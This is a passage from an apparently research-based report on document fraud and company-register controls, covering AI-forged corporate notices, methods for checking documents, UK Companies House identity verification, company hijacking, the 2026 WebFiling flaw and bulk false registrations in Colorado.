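Simiao Ren co-wrote AIForge-Doc, DocForge-Bench and the reviewer study, which means much of this evidence comes from people linked to one company. Fu and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese universities and Baidu, found the same broad weakness.

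### Fabricated corporate notices in China

In April 2026 two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, reported on fabricated corporate notices, including a poster announcing a false executive appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, use the reports to show how image models that write legible text and copy official layouts can imitate administrative records. The reporters also tested the tools and were able to change portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents by typing requests. These tests don't measure how often criminals use the tools.

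In China, a company's official seal has much the same authority as a signature. A physical seal takes some effort to copy, but an image model can draw a picture of one along with the document's text. Some image models can also search the web while they work, so they can reproduce a real company's emblem. The recipient of a notice therefore can't judge whether it is genuine by how accurate the emblem is.

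A forger can also invent a reference number or copy one from a real notice. The number is useful only if someone looks it up in the issuer's records and compares the rest of the notice with the entry. Checking only that the number exists is not enough, because a copied number leads to a real record about something else. If Larkfield's supplier received a notice that the company had dissolved, a search of the register would show whether the state had recorded the dissolution.

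Some image generators attach a signed label or an invisible watermark to their pictures. Finding either on a supposed bank statement is good evidence that the statement is fake. The absence of a mark proves little, because a screenshot can remove a label and some generators add no marks. The marks also show only how a file was made, so a poster marked as AI-made can still announce a real appointment.

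Evidence from actual fraud is thin. Wu, Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that digital forgeries made up 57% of document fraud in 2024, overtaking physical counterfeits. Wu, Li and colleagues trace a matching figure to Entrust, an identity-verification company, and caution that it covers only forgeries detected among Entrust's customers and does not separate AI from ordinary editing. They also found that published warnings about invoice fraud do not link any documented case to a named image model. AI-made invoices are clearly possible, but this evidence does not show how many there are.

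### Comparing names and numbers

A reviewer who can't rely on appearance can still compare the details in the files, examine how the software built each file, and obtain the record from its issuer. These checks are listed roughly from easiest to most conclusive.

A review should compare names, addresses, account numbers and taxpayer numbers, first within each file and then across all of them. This was the only method that worked in the reviewer study, but the reviewers did it badly. They missed 14 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and raised valid concerns about only 5 of the 78 that were contradicted by other files. Software is well suited to this work because comparing a taxpayer number across 40 files is tedious.

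The software first has to read the numbers correctly. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on extracting fields from images of documents. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 82.4 out of 100 across 11 kinds of document, but only 53.9 on commercial ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Even small error rates matter when a check compares many files. Suppose the software reads an account number correctly 95% of the time, and Larkfield's number appears on ten pages. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten packages from honest companies would appear to contain a contradiction. A person should therefore look at the page before anyone accuses the customer.

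Software can often copy text directly from a PDF, which avoids misreading it. But Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) show that the text software extracts from a valid PDF can be made to differ from the text on the screen. A reviewer's software should therefore also read the displayed page as an image and compare the two versions. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes a system that includes this check, which its developers tried on real medical certificates.

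Software can also check whether a document is consistent, for example whether the lines of an invoice add up to the total. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for such contradictions along with visual flaws. In one example, it flagged a baseball card that gave a batting average of .381 for a player with 135 hits in 480 attempts, which is .281. They report a score 23.4% better than GPT-4o's on one benchmark, but according to Zhao and colleagues that benchmark consists of pictures of shopfronts and signs. Arithmetic checks would also have missed the forgeries in the reviewer study, because the agents did not change any amounts.

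A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Larkfield may have several accounts or may have moved, and two banks may hide different digits of an account number. A perfect match also does not show that the files are genuine. A forger can avoid the contradictions that the reviewers caught by using the same false account number in every file. Someone can also generate several images from the same reference pictures, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are genuine.

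### Examining the file

A PDF often records which program produced it, whether anyone saved changes later and which fonts it uses. These details are hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the issuer. For example, a second save is routine in a statement from a bank that adds its signature that way, but suspicious if the bank's system never writes a modification date.

El Jakani and colleagues built a tool around this idea. It learns from genuine files how an issuer's documents normally look inside, then reports each way a new file differs from that profile. They tested it on artificial medical certificates from two invented issuers. The tool flagged all 300 forgeries made with an ordinary editor, including those where the forger had also restored the file's basic details, and none of the 60 genuine certificates. When the researchers replaced the issuer profiles with general rules,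 the tool flagged every file, genuine or forged.

The tool also missed all 60 forgeries in which the forger knew the issuer's profile and matched it. Its score of 300 out of 300 is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool applies fixed rules and gave the same result for every certificate of the same kind. In effect, the test covered five simpler forgery methods at two issuers.

The agents in the reviewer study kept each issuer's fonts, so their work looks more like the forgeries that the tool missed. But they left the real customer's name in some bookmarks, where a program that lists a file's hidden text would find it without an issuer profile. This check is worth running as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that a document is genuine. El Jakani and colleagues define their tool's "authentic" result as consistent with the issuer's files, not proven genuine.

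A photograph or scan of a statement contains none of the original PDF's structure, so a bank that wants to examine the file should ask customers to send the one they downloaded. The bank also needs genuine samples from each issuer, and must update its profile of that issuer's files whenever the issuer changes its software. This is realistic when the issuer is a large bank whose statements arrive every day, but less so when it is a small water company.

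### Obtaining the record from its issuer

The strongest check is to get the information from the organisation that holds it instead of judging the customer's copy. A bank can search the state register for the certificate, ask the customer to authorise another bank to send the account details directly, or contact Larkfield's largest customer about an invoice. To test an address, it can post a code there and ask the applicant to enter it.

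Ren and colleagues recommend comparing bank statements with the bank's own records but did not test this. The argument is that a forged statement doesn't change the bank's records, so even a perfectly consistent forgery should fail the comparison. None of the studies above measured how many forgeries such comparisons would stop.

A reviewer who checks a document with its issuer must make sure to reach the real one. In one of El Jakani and colleagues' tests, the forger replaced a certificate's QR code with one pointing to another website, which might have falsely confirmed that the certificate was genuine. Phone numbers and email addresses printed on a document carry the same risk, so the reviewer should look up the issuer's contact details independently.

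An issuer can also confirm misleading information, as a company register does after a company is hijacked. If the woman who invented Anna Reyes has already opened a bank account elsewhere in that name, her statements will be genuine and that bank can confirm them.

The time needed to confirm a document with its source varies so much that the order of checks should depend on the document. A search of the register takes a minute or two, so there is little reason to examine a certificate of good standing for visual flaws first. A landlord may take a week to answer, so quicker comparisons are more useful for a lease. A board resolution has no outside issuer, and few companies hold a signed credential that could replace it. For a large loan, the bank can confirm the resolution by calling Larkfield's second director on a number it found without Reyes's help.

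## Verifying every company director in the United Kingdom

Several checks on a company's papers end with a search of the company register. In the United Kingdom, Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register, has begun verifying the identity of everyone who runs or controls a company. It expected six to seven million people to go through these identity checks in the first year.

### A register kept on good faith

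Companies House dates from 1844, and until recently it worked much like a ministerial filing office in the United States. Lipson explains in *Getting Companies House in order* that it relied on good faith and registered new firms without investigation if their forms were complete. Its register has listed Donald Duck as a company director, according to Colliander's Swedish article *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* ("Donald Duck on the board", 2026). *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026) reports that it has also listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader.

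Joke names such as Darth Vader probably did little harm, because no bank would lend to someone using one. The bigger problem was that the register accepted plausible invented names just as easily. Companies House told a parliamentary committee that 15% to 20% of companies had incorrect information, probably near the upper end of that range, whether through fraud or error. On a register of 5.5 million companies, that would be about a million, but the estimate includes companies with out-of-date addresses as well as those with invented directors.

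The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar a duty to keep the register accurate and to stop companies from carrying out unlawful activities. The first new powers took effect on 4 March 2024, according to Companies House's timetable for the changes, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*. Since then, Companies House has been able to query and reject suspicious filings, remove more false information without a court order and share data with law enforcement.

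Companies House used these powers for more than a year and a half before identity checks became compulsory. Its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), presented to Parliament, gives the totals. A person with significant control (PSC) is the UK's nearest equivalent to a beneficial owner and usually holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes.

| Action by 31 March 2026 | Number |
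|---|---|
| Removed a company's registered office address | 151,000 |
| Removed an officer's address | 119,000 |
| Removed a PSC's address | 95,200 |
| Redacted personal data used without consent from an incorporation document | 77,900 |
| Removed a document | 22,900 |

One false company could appear in several rows, so adding the rows together doesn't give the number of fraudulent companies. Most of the work concerned misused addresses, which are also the most common complaint in Indiana and Mississippi. When Companies House removes a registered office address, it substitutes its own and strikes the company off unless the company supplies a proper one.

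Some of the false information had nothing to do with identity. The High Court shut down five companies that had no real business but had filed false, and in some cases forged, accounts showing turnovers of up to £642 million. The companies had named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. The report mentions poor-quality documentation but does not attribute the forgeries to AI. Verifying the directors would not have exposed the false accounts, although it might have made the directors easier to find.

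### Who must verify, and by when

The duty to verify took effect on 18 November 2025. It covers directors, people with significant control (PSCs) and members of limited liability partnerships (LLPs), whatever their nationality. Companies House phased it in over 12 months, mostly by tying it to the confirmation statement, the annual filing in which a company confirms that its details on the register are correct.

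| Role | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Director of a new company | Before the company is formed |
| New director of an existing company | Before the company reports the appointment |
| New PSC | Within 14 days |
| Existing director | With the company's next confirmation statement, due by 17 November 2026 at the latest |
| Existing PSC who is also a director | Within 14 days of the confirmation statement date |
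| Existing PSC who is not a director | In the first 14 days of their birth month |

A person first passes an identity check and receives an 11-character personal code. They must then supply the code for each role they hold, along with a statement that they have verified their identity.

Suppose Anna Reyes forms a British company, Larkfield Pumps Ltd, and owns all its shares. She verifies her identity once and receives a personal code. She gives the code as a director when she forms the company, and again as its person with significant control (PSC) within 14 days. If she joins the board of another company next year, she uses the same code.

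The code lets the registrar see that one person holds all three roles. Names and birth dates are unreliable for this because a person can appear as "Anna Reyes" in one filing and "A. M. Reyes" in another. When the duty began, Companies House (2025) said that linking directorships would help it expose disqualified directors and identify criminal networks.

A director's personal code doesn't prove that she agreed to every appointment. She may give it to her accountant, whose assistant types it into the form, and the registrar sees only the code and the accompanying statement.

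### Two ways to get a code

A person can verify directly for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service. The usual method is a camera check of a passport or driving licence, or a scan of the passport's chip. Some people can instead answer security questions, and others can verify at a Post Office. The technology comes from iProov and its subcontractors Veriff and Inverid, according to Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*.

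An authorised corporate service provider (ACSP), such as an accountant, solicitor or formation agent, can verify a director's identity instead. An ACSP must register with Companies House and have a UK supervisor for anti-money-laundering purposes. It may charge for the check and may do it remotely.

Companies House sets out the minimum steps in its guidance to ACSPs. The person gives their name, any former names, date of birth, email address and 12 months of address history. The ACSP then chooses between two ways of checking documents.

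| | GOV.UK One Login | ACSP using validation technology | ACSP using a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Usually a passport or driving licence; security questions for some people | One photo identity document | Two documents, at least one with a photo |
| Document check | Software, including chip reading | Software tests physical security features and any cryptographic ones | A person trained to detect false documents |
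| Face check | Software compares a new photograph with the document | The ACSP or its software compares the person with the document | The reviewer compares the person with the document, in person or remotely |
| Who decides | The government service | The ACSP | The ACSP |

The ACSP must also guard against synthetic identities. If the documents don't confirm the person's address history, or the person has changed their name, the ACSP should ask for more evidence. It should look for signs of a real person's activity, such as recent bank transactions, bills sent to a home address or a passport used over time. It keeps copies of everything for seven years, along with records of failed attempts. Companies House receives details such as the passport number, but not the copies.

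In its 2024 factsheet *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the UK government promised that ACSP checks would achieve "the same level of assurance" as the direct route. Whether they do depends on the ACSP. An accountant who has met a client every year for ten years knows more about her than a camera check could establish, while a formation agent in a distant country has only the files its customer sends.

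The ACSP route is probably weakest when a human reviewer works remotely. The reviewer can accept a passport and a utility bill or bank statement, and sees both only on a screen. The extra evidence used to guard against synthetic identities also consists largely of statements and bills. AI agents can alter bank statements cleanly, and the loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study cleared most of the altered files.

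An ACSP may also rely on old evidence. On the Companies House blog (2025), a staff member told a reader who asked whether copies were acceptable that an agent who had already checked a client might be confident enough to verify them without seeing the documents again. This is reasonable for an accountant who has had the same client for ten years, but Companies House can't easily distinguish that accountant from an agent who saw one scan three years ago.

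One Login has different weaknesses. A thief with enough of Reyes's personal data might be able to answer its security questions. Biometric Update also reported that the government began exploring in October 2025 whether to buy an identity fraud check for One Login. Because One Login is a central service, one improvement reaches every applicant at once, whereas Companies House would have to persuade more than 10,000 ACSPs to change.

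By 31 March 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes, and ACSPs had verified 783,000 people, or about one in five. Fraudsters may use ACSPs more or less often than honest applicants do, just as they may choose differently between passport chips and camera checks.

### The first year's results

Progress is hard to follow because Companies House switched during the year from a count of people to percentages for each role. In January 2026 its chief executive reported that more than 2.5 million people had codes (King, 2026, *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency*). At the end of June, 55% of directors, 50% of LLP members and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed their identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*).

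Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that, as of November, around 90% of live companies had complied and the agency had verified more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is one role held by one person, so Reyes would count twice for Larkfield Pumps Ltd alone.

Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that 88.1% of companies had complied by 11 November, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. If the percentages apply to a register of about 5.5 million, roughly 650,000 companies had not complied a week before the transition ended. The 11.4% may include companies that received a letter and did nothing.

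The 88.1% covers requirements linked to the confirmation statement, mainly those for directors. PSCs were further behind in June, and Spotlight on Corruption reports that 183,000 of them were in default in May. Part of the reason may be that people who are both director and PSC don't realise they must give their code twice. *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, says this extra step is easily overlooked.

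Companies House also counts over 75,000 corrections to personal data following verification, and it identified 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. The corrections equal about 0.6% of the verified appointments. They make the register more accurate, but their number does not measure fraud, because a correction may only fix a misspelt name or a wrong birth date.

Behaviour around the start date is more suggestive. In the week before the duty began, companies changed directors 18,500 times, 68% more than at the same time in 2024. PSC changes rose by 62% that week and by 96% in the following fortnight. Between 18 November 2025 and 31 March 2026, Companies House received 139,000 applications to strike off a company, about 27,000 (24%) more than a year earlier.

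Some of those leaving may have been false directors. Others may have been retired spouses who had sat on a family company's board for years and didn't want to fill in another form. Closing an unused company is also a sensible response to a new obligation, and the Companies House fee changes on 1 February 2026 could have prompted some closures.

In a survey, 86% of customers called the identity check straightforward, and by March there had been about one complaint for every 5,000 people verified. People who gave up, or who never started because they had no suitable document, may not appear in either figure. According to ICAEW, neither One Login nor the Post Office can process some applicants, including politically exposed persons, who hold or have held prominent public positions.

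### Letters, convictions and fines

Under its enforcement policy, Companies House starts with reminders, then sends a default letter once a deadline has passed. The recipient has 28 days to explain any exceptional circumstances, according to Companies House's *Make a representation for not filing an identity verification statement*. After that the agency can issue a financial penalty, prosecute or refer the case to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct. It is more likely to prosecute someone who has committed three or more offences in five years, and it gives priority to cases involving fraudulent identity documents or other evidence of crime.

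Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, according to a Freedom of Information request by Spotlight on Corruption. That is almost one letter for every five companies on the register, but one company can receive several letters. Since about 90% of companies had complied by November, many of the recipients must have complied late.

The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions for identity verification offences on 16 September 2026. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes three defendants. One director of a property company had signed its accounts while unverified, and she completed the check about nine months late, shortly before the hearing. The court fined her £166. Her fellow director, who had verified his own identity but took no reasonable steps to stop her from acting,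 received the largest fine, £307. The director of a clothing company, who had also signed accounts while unverified, was fined £80.

Costs and a victim surcharge brought the totals to £317, £515 and £197. All three defendants were also convicted over a late confirmation statement in the same proceedings. They had put off a legal duty, and nothing in the announcement suggests that any of them had a false identity.

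The sums are small compared with what a fraudulent loan can bring in. Spotlight on Corruption argues that the letters will be meaningless without strong enforcement, and puts the largest fine at £2,000. That figure seems to describe the penalties Companies House can impose itself, because the government's factsheet says offenders can also face a level 5 fine in court, which is unlimited in England and Wales. Courts can also disqualify directors. *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says* (Young, 2026) reports 23 disqualifications and 360 convictions in one quarter of 2026, for filing offences in general.

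Larger fines would do more to hurry late directors than to deter people from inventing directors, since a court can't collect money from someone who doesn't exist. Rejecting the company's filings and eventually striking it off is a more useful sanction against an invented director. Companies House also plans to put notes on the public register where people have missed the deadline, although it has not announced a start date. Suppliers and banks that look up the company would then see a warning even if no one has proved an offence.

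### The 33,675 overdue companies

If a director doesn't exist, the company may be unable to file its confirmation statement. Shareflo, which sells software for managing company shares and compliance, used this idea to estimate how many directors are false. Its *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* finds 33,675 companies with overdue statements and at least one director with no sign of verification.

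Shareflo started with more than three million active private companies in Companies House's public data. It looked for those with confirmation statements one to twelve months late, excluding shorter delays because they might reflect ordinary administration. It then narrowed the group in steps.

| Step | Companies left |
|---|---|
| One to twelve months overdue on 1 September 2026 | 56,710 |
| Not similarly late a year earlier, with at least one human director | 52,397 |
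| Still overdue on 19 September | 38,996 |
| At least one director with no evidence of verification at another company | 33,675 |

The timing is the strongest part of the analysis. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of companies one to twelve months late grew by 138.5%, while the number with shorter delays rose modestly and the number with longer delays hardly changed. The rise is therefore concentrated among companies whose deadlines fell after the duty began, and the duty probably caused most of it. Colliander adds Shareflo's argument that these companies had a year's notice and had filed on time the year before.

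But the duty could make a company late even if all its directors are real. Shareflo acknowledges that it can't show that any individual company is fraudulent, and there are several reasons to think many are not.

Directors who have no code look the same in the data as directors who have one but haven't used it. An existing director normally supplies the code with the confirmation statement, so if she has only one company and its statement is overdue, the register probably won't show her as verified, even if she has had her code since April.

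Some lateness is also normal. A rise of 138.5% to 56,710 implies that about 23,800 companies were one to twelve months late in September 2025, before the duty existed. Removing companies that were late in both years doesn't remove all ordinary latecomers, because different companies fall behind each year. If the same proportion of ordinary and additional latecomers reached the last row of the table, about 20,000 of the 33,675 would be due to the new duty, for whatever reason.

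The intermediate steps also suggest ordinary delay. About a quarter of the 52,397 companies filed within 18 days, so their directors were evidently able to verify. Another 5,321 companies were still late although every director had verified elsewhere, so something other than identity verification was delaying them.

One reluctant or absent director can block a company's filing. The property company in the first prosecutions had one verified director and one who delayed for nine months. In Shareflo's data, it could have looked the same as a company with an invented director. Geary, whose firm Law Debenture sells verification as an ACSP, lists unaccepted documents, unrecognised foreign documents and faults in the app as the most common reasons for rejection. Law Debenture also describes urgent requests from people who missed their deadline because they didn't know about the duty.

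Shareflo found that the unresolved companies were disproportionately in sectors such as construction, retail and hospitality, and in deprived urban areas. It associates these sectors with fraud, but they also contain many very small firms without an accountant to remind them of the deadline. Colliander reports that more than 63% of the late companies were micro-businesses.

Before the duty began, Tax Policy Associates (2025) found that companies with no UK director were twice as likely to file their confirmation statement late, but no more likely to file their accounts late. Some of these companies may be fraudulent, but overseas directors are also the people most likely to hold a foreign document that One Login rejects.

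Shareflo sells compliance tools and benefits from the publicity a large number brings, so 33,675 is best read as a count of companies worth checking. The count may also miss some false directors, because it excludes dormant companies and companies that replaced an invented director with a real person before filing. Companies House could quickly improve on it, because it knows which of these directors have codes and could contact a random sample of the rest.

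### Paid front directors

The woman who invented Anna Reyes would now have a harder job in Britain, because she would need a document that passes One Login or satisfies an ACSP. She could simply pay a real person to act as director instead. According to Biometric Update, the financial fraud expert Graham Barrow told The Times that people were accepting just £500 to become a "ghost director", and that more British people were already fronting companies controlled from overseas.

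Better detection of AI-made fakes could increase demand for front directors, because a fraudster whose forgeries are rejected has little reason to keep trying if they can pay a willing person £500 instead. The agency's own assessment lists front directors among the common forms of abuse.

Verifying the identity of people with significant control (PSCs) ought to catch the man who controls a company through a front, but it works only if he declares himself. If he tells Reyes, his front, to register as both director and PSC, the checks confirm only that she is Reyes. He has then caused a false filing, and Companies House needs other evidence to discover it, such as bank records or a pattern across companies.

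Verification still makes fronts more expensive and easier to trace. Fraudsters could once invent a director for free, but now they need a real person who can be questioned and prosecuted. If they use the same front for 40 companies, all 40 appear under one code. Hiring 40 people at £500 each would avoid this, but it would cost £20,000 and leave 40 potential witnesses. A front who appears at only one company and pays the bills on time may never attract attention.

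### Gaps in who has to verify

ACSPs carry out identity checks under varying supervision, since accountants, solicitors and formation agents answer to different anti-money-laundering supervisors. Companies House can check agents at random, and by 31 March 2026 its lists showed 56 removed and 74 suspended. That is about 1% of the more than 10,000 agents, which could mean that nearly all do the job properly or that few have been inspected. The Companies House report to Parliament also lists complicit ACSPs as a form of abuse.

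The report describes three connected firms that helped register more than 11,000 UK companies, mainly for clients based in China. The firms had not registered for supervision and made no anti-money-laundering checks. More than half of their clients' companies have since faced enforcement action, and the High Court has shut the firms down.

Firms like these can't verify identities because they are not ACSPs, but the law will not stop unregistered agents from filing documents for clients until November 2027 at the earliest. Companies House also intends to verify the identity of anyone who submits a document. In January 2026 King expected these checks to begin no earlier than that November, but the August timetable moved the earliest date to November 2027. Until the checks begin, a person can file changes to someone else's company without proving who they are. A flaw in the WebFiling service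 that became public in March 2026 could have let outsiders file such changes, according to Kingsley Napley (2026).

When a company is a PSC, a member of an LLP or a director of another company, the people who run it don't yet have to verify in that capacity. Limited partnerships are also exempt for now. Spotlight on Corruption points out that the government has given no timeline for including these groups.

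The gap for corporate directors is limited because UK law already requires every company to have at least one human director, who must verify their identity. When the planned restrictions take effect, a corporate director will have to be a UK company with only verified human directors. The gap is more serious for people with significant control, because the real owner can control a company through another company whose officers nobody has checked.

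### False identities that pass the check

Companies House's June report gives no example of a false identity that passed verification, but this is weak evidence that none has. A director verified under a false identity looks like any other verified director, and would probably be discovered only when a lender lost money or investigators examined the company for another reason, which could take years.

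Given the tests of camera checks described earlier, some false identities have probably got through. Suppose that six million people apply, one in 10,000 uses a false identity, and the checks miss 10% of those, the limit NIST allows for false documents. Companies House would then have verified 60 false identities, or 600 if one in 1,000 applicants used one. Either number would be small next to the 12 million appointments, but a few hundred false directors could still hold many companies.

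Finding false identities on the register requires comparing it with records from elsewhere. Cifas (2026), a not-for-profit fraud prevention service, announced on 8 September 2026 that Companies House had joined its National Fraud Database, through which more than 800 member organisations, including banks and insurers, share fraud data. The registrar could now learn of a director whose details a bank has already linked to a fraud, but the database will not include an invented person whom no member has caught.

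Identity fraud made up 59% of the cases that Cifas members recorded in the first half of 2026. Most of these probably concerned bank accounts, loans and insurance rather than company registrations, and Cifas did not attribute any share of them to AI. Companies House already uses AI to help staff find anomalies, according to King.

*Reforms to Companies House* describes a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, due in spring 2027. The review will examine how well Companies House is carrying out the reforms, whether they are improving the quality and usefulness of the register, and how well the agency works with others against economic crime. The auditors could learn more than they can from any published figure by rechecking the identities of a random sample of verified directors.

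## Preventing company hijacking and bulk false registrations

Verifying directors does not stop a stranger from altering a company's record, or someone else from forming thousands of companies in a state that requires no identification. A register needs separate controls for these two kinds of fraud, and criminals were committing both without AI.

### From a false filing to a loan

A company hijacker usually wants to use the company's reputation to borrow money. Suppose Larkfield Pumps has traded for 12 years and has no debts. A stranger files a change naming himself president and moving the main office to an address where he can collect the post, then applies for a $50,000 credit line. The lender searches the register, sees a 12-year-old company in good standing with the applicant as president, and approves the credit line. Anna Reyes, the real president, learns of it when a debt collector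 calls.

The filing office has several chances to interrupt this before the lender pays.

| What the stranger does | Control | How the control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account with the filing office | Login | Anyone can open an account |
| Submits a change to Larkfield's record | Authentication code, or a list of accounts that may file for Larkfield | He gets hold of the code, or the software doesn't ask for it |
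| Waits for the change to appear | Alert to the owner | The owner never signed up, or the alert goes to the stranger |
| Revives a dissolved company instead | Photo identification and a sworn statement | He shows a forged document, or a genuine one belonging to someone with no link to the company |
| Shows the altered record to a lender | A public note that someone disputes the filing | Nobody has complained yet |

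The order matters because a lender may pay within days, while an owner may need weeks to get a false filing removed.

### Logins, company codes and alerts

The office can tell from a login which account submitted a filing, but this protects Larkfield only if the office also controls which accounts may file for which companies. In the United Kingdom, a user normally needs both the company's public number and its secret authentication code to file (Marjoribanks, 2026, *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue*). A company has one code at a time, so a former bookkeeper may still know it unless the directors have changed it.

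Such controls are far from universal in the United States. Of the 20 states that answered the recent NASS survey, 11 use passwords or other verification for online filing, and most of those require it. Thirteen offer to notify a company by email or text when someone files a document about it, 12 track complaints, and seven use fraud-detection or data-analysis tools. At least two states therefore offer alerts without any login check, so a hijacking there would be discovered only after the state had accepted the filing.

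States that take fraud seriously may have been more likely to answer. If none of the 30 states that didn't answer had a login check, the national share would be 22% rather than 55%. The true figure is probably between the two.

Alerts are cheap and delay nobody, but they work only if they reach the right person quickly. Companies House offers a free service called Follow, which emails subscribers whenever someone files a document for a company they have chosen. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) explains that Follow covers only changes that appear on the public register. A company's registered email address is private, so a hijacker could change it without triggering an alert and then receive the company's official messages.

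An office can prevent this by sending a notice, whenever a record changes, to the contact details it held before the change. It should send these notices by default, since the owners who never sign up for them are probably the ones who rarely look at their record.

Owners also have to believe the alert. Companies receive so many official-looking letters selling filing services that Colorado created a penalty for deceptive ones. Such letters must now state in large type that they are advertisements, according to *Throwing the Book at Fraudulent Business Filings*, a presentation by the state's deputy Secretary of State (Beall, 2024). Generative AI makes convincing false alerts easier to write, so genuine ones should ask owners to visit the register in the usual way, without following a link in the message.

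### Reviving a dissolved company

An alert does little good when a company has closed and its owners no longer read its email. Colorado therefore asks for photo identification before it reinstates a company dissolved for two years or longer. According to NASS, the applicant must also file a sworn statement, and both requirements also apply to anyone curing a delinquency of five years or longer.

Photo identification shows who is making a request, but not whether that person has any connection with the company. To check that, the office also has to compare the name with the last officers, members or filers on record. The comparison wouldn't catch a stranger who forged a licence in a former director's name, and those names are public in many states. It would also flag some legitimate applicants, such as people who had bought or inherited the business. But it would stop a stranger who used his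 own licence, and it would leave staff with a short list of cases that need a telephone call.

The two-year threshold gives more recently dissolved companies less protection. This is a reasonable compromise, since most honest reinstatements probably come from owners who missed a report and want to resume trading. The old contact details for recently dissolved companies are also more likely to work.

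NASS describes two other approaches. Ohio limits reinstatement to two years after the state cancels a company, so fraudsters can't revive long-closed companies. An honest owner who misses the deadline must form a new company and loses the old formation date. North Carolina uses a company's filing history to undo a hijacking, and accepts a sworn statement from a known previous filer as sufficient proof that a later filing was unauthorised. This is quick for owners who have always filed personally, but slower for those whose filings were made by an accountant who has since retired.

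### The WebFiling flaw

From 11 October 2025 to 13 March 2026, a flaw in WebFiling, Companies House's online filing service, let a person logged in for one company reach another company's private pages without its authentication code. The agency traced the flaw to a system update. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the update was part of the wider reforms under the 2023 Act, which were intended to make the register more reliable.

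Someone using the flaw could see the full dates of birth and home addresses of directors and people with significant control (PSCs), along with the company's registered email address. They could also file new documents, such as accounts or a change of director. According to Companies House, they could not alter existing filings or see passport data or personal codes. People who had applied to protect their details under the Companies Act were not affected.

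John Hewitt of the corporate services provider Ghost Mail discovered the problem on 12 March. When he couldn't get a response from Companies House, he contacted Dan Neidle, the tax campaigner who runs Tax Policy Associates. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) describes how the two tested it on companies whose owners had agreed. Hewitt submitted a change to Neidle's own address and received a submission number. The confirmation email went to Hewitt, and Neidle received nothing.

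Neidle told Companies House, which closed WebFiling at 1.30pm on 13 March and reopened it on the morning of 16 March. The test change had not appeared on the record by then, possibly because Companies House had blocked it. The agency confirmed that such filings had been technically possible.

Neidle's security advisers thought there was a high chance that criminals had found the flaw, given how long it stayed open. They suggested that a careful group might hijack 20 small companies a week and borrow £50,000 in the name of each. That would bring in £1 million a week, or about £22 million over the life of the flaw. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how criminals could have stolen large sums without mass downloads. They would have needed only a login, which Neidle pointed out anyone could get by forming a company for £100.

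The official account developed over four months:

- On 16 March, Companies House had no reports that anyone had seen or changed data without permission.
- On 19 March the business minister, McDougall (2026), in *Companies House*, told Parliament that it was not yet possible to determine how many accounts were involved.
- By 8 April, the agency had found a very small number of cases of unauthorised access or attempted changes, which it believed were linked. It had no evidence of wider use.
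- In July, Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) put the overall impact at "very low" and reported that the data-protection regulator had closed its case.

This makes the worst scenario unlikely. Neidle had argued that ordinary system logs should show which accounts had opened the pages of unrelated companies, and the April finding suggests that investigators could trace at least some of that activity. But the conclusion comes mainly from Companies House, which was responsible for the flaw and has not published how many companies were involved, what changes anyone attempted, or whether Hewitt's tests are among the cases it counted. It planned an internal review, followed by an independent third-party review.

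In a separate answer on 19 March, McDougall confirmed that the problem did not extend to the identity verification service. This reassured people who had uploaded passports but did not change the risk of hijacking. WebFiling had failed to check whether the person filing could act for the company, and identity verification does not establish that. Even if every user had verified their identity, the flaw would still have let a verified person change a stranger's company.

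Verified accounts would still have helped investigators afterwards by letting them link each suspicious filing to a named person. A fraudster would have needed a false identity or a paid stand-in to use the flaw without being traced.

The exposed data could also weaken other checks. A thief with a director's full date of birth and home address is more likely to get past security questions or a help desk, and changing a home address is much harder than changing a password.

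### Colorado's 15,830 companies at one address

People who register companies in bulk don't need to hijack existing ones. According to Beall, Colorado sued defendants who had filed 15,830 registrations for new LLCs at a single address in Northglenn, near Denver. The state asked for a court order, financial penalties and its legal fees. *Colorado home addresses are being used to register thousands of fake businesses*, a July 2026 article in the Denver newspaper Westword, puts the total at more than 15,400 and attributes the filings to one man who used a stranger's home address. Neither account gives the outcome of the suit.

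He filed when Colorado charged $1 per registration. The table shows what it would cost to register this group of companies and two later groups at that fee and at the current $50.

| Registrations | Number | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northglenn home, during the discount | 15,830 | $15,830 | $791,500 |
| Virtual mailboxes at one Denver address | 12,000 | $12,000 | $600,000 |
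| Filings by Yufeng Services, from April 2026 | 6,400 | $6,400 | $320,000 |

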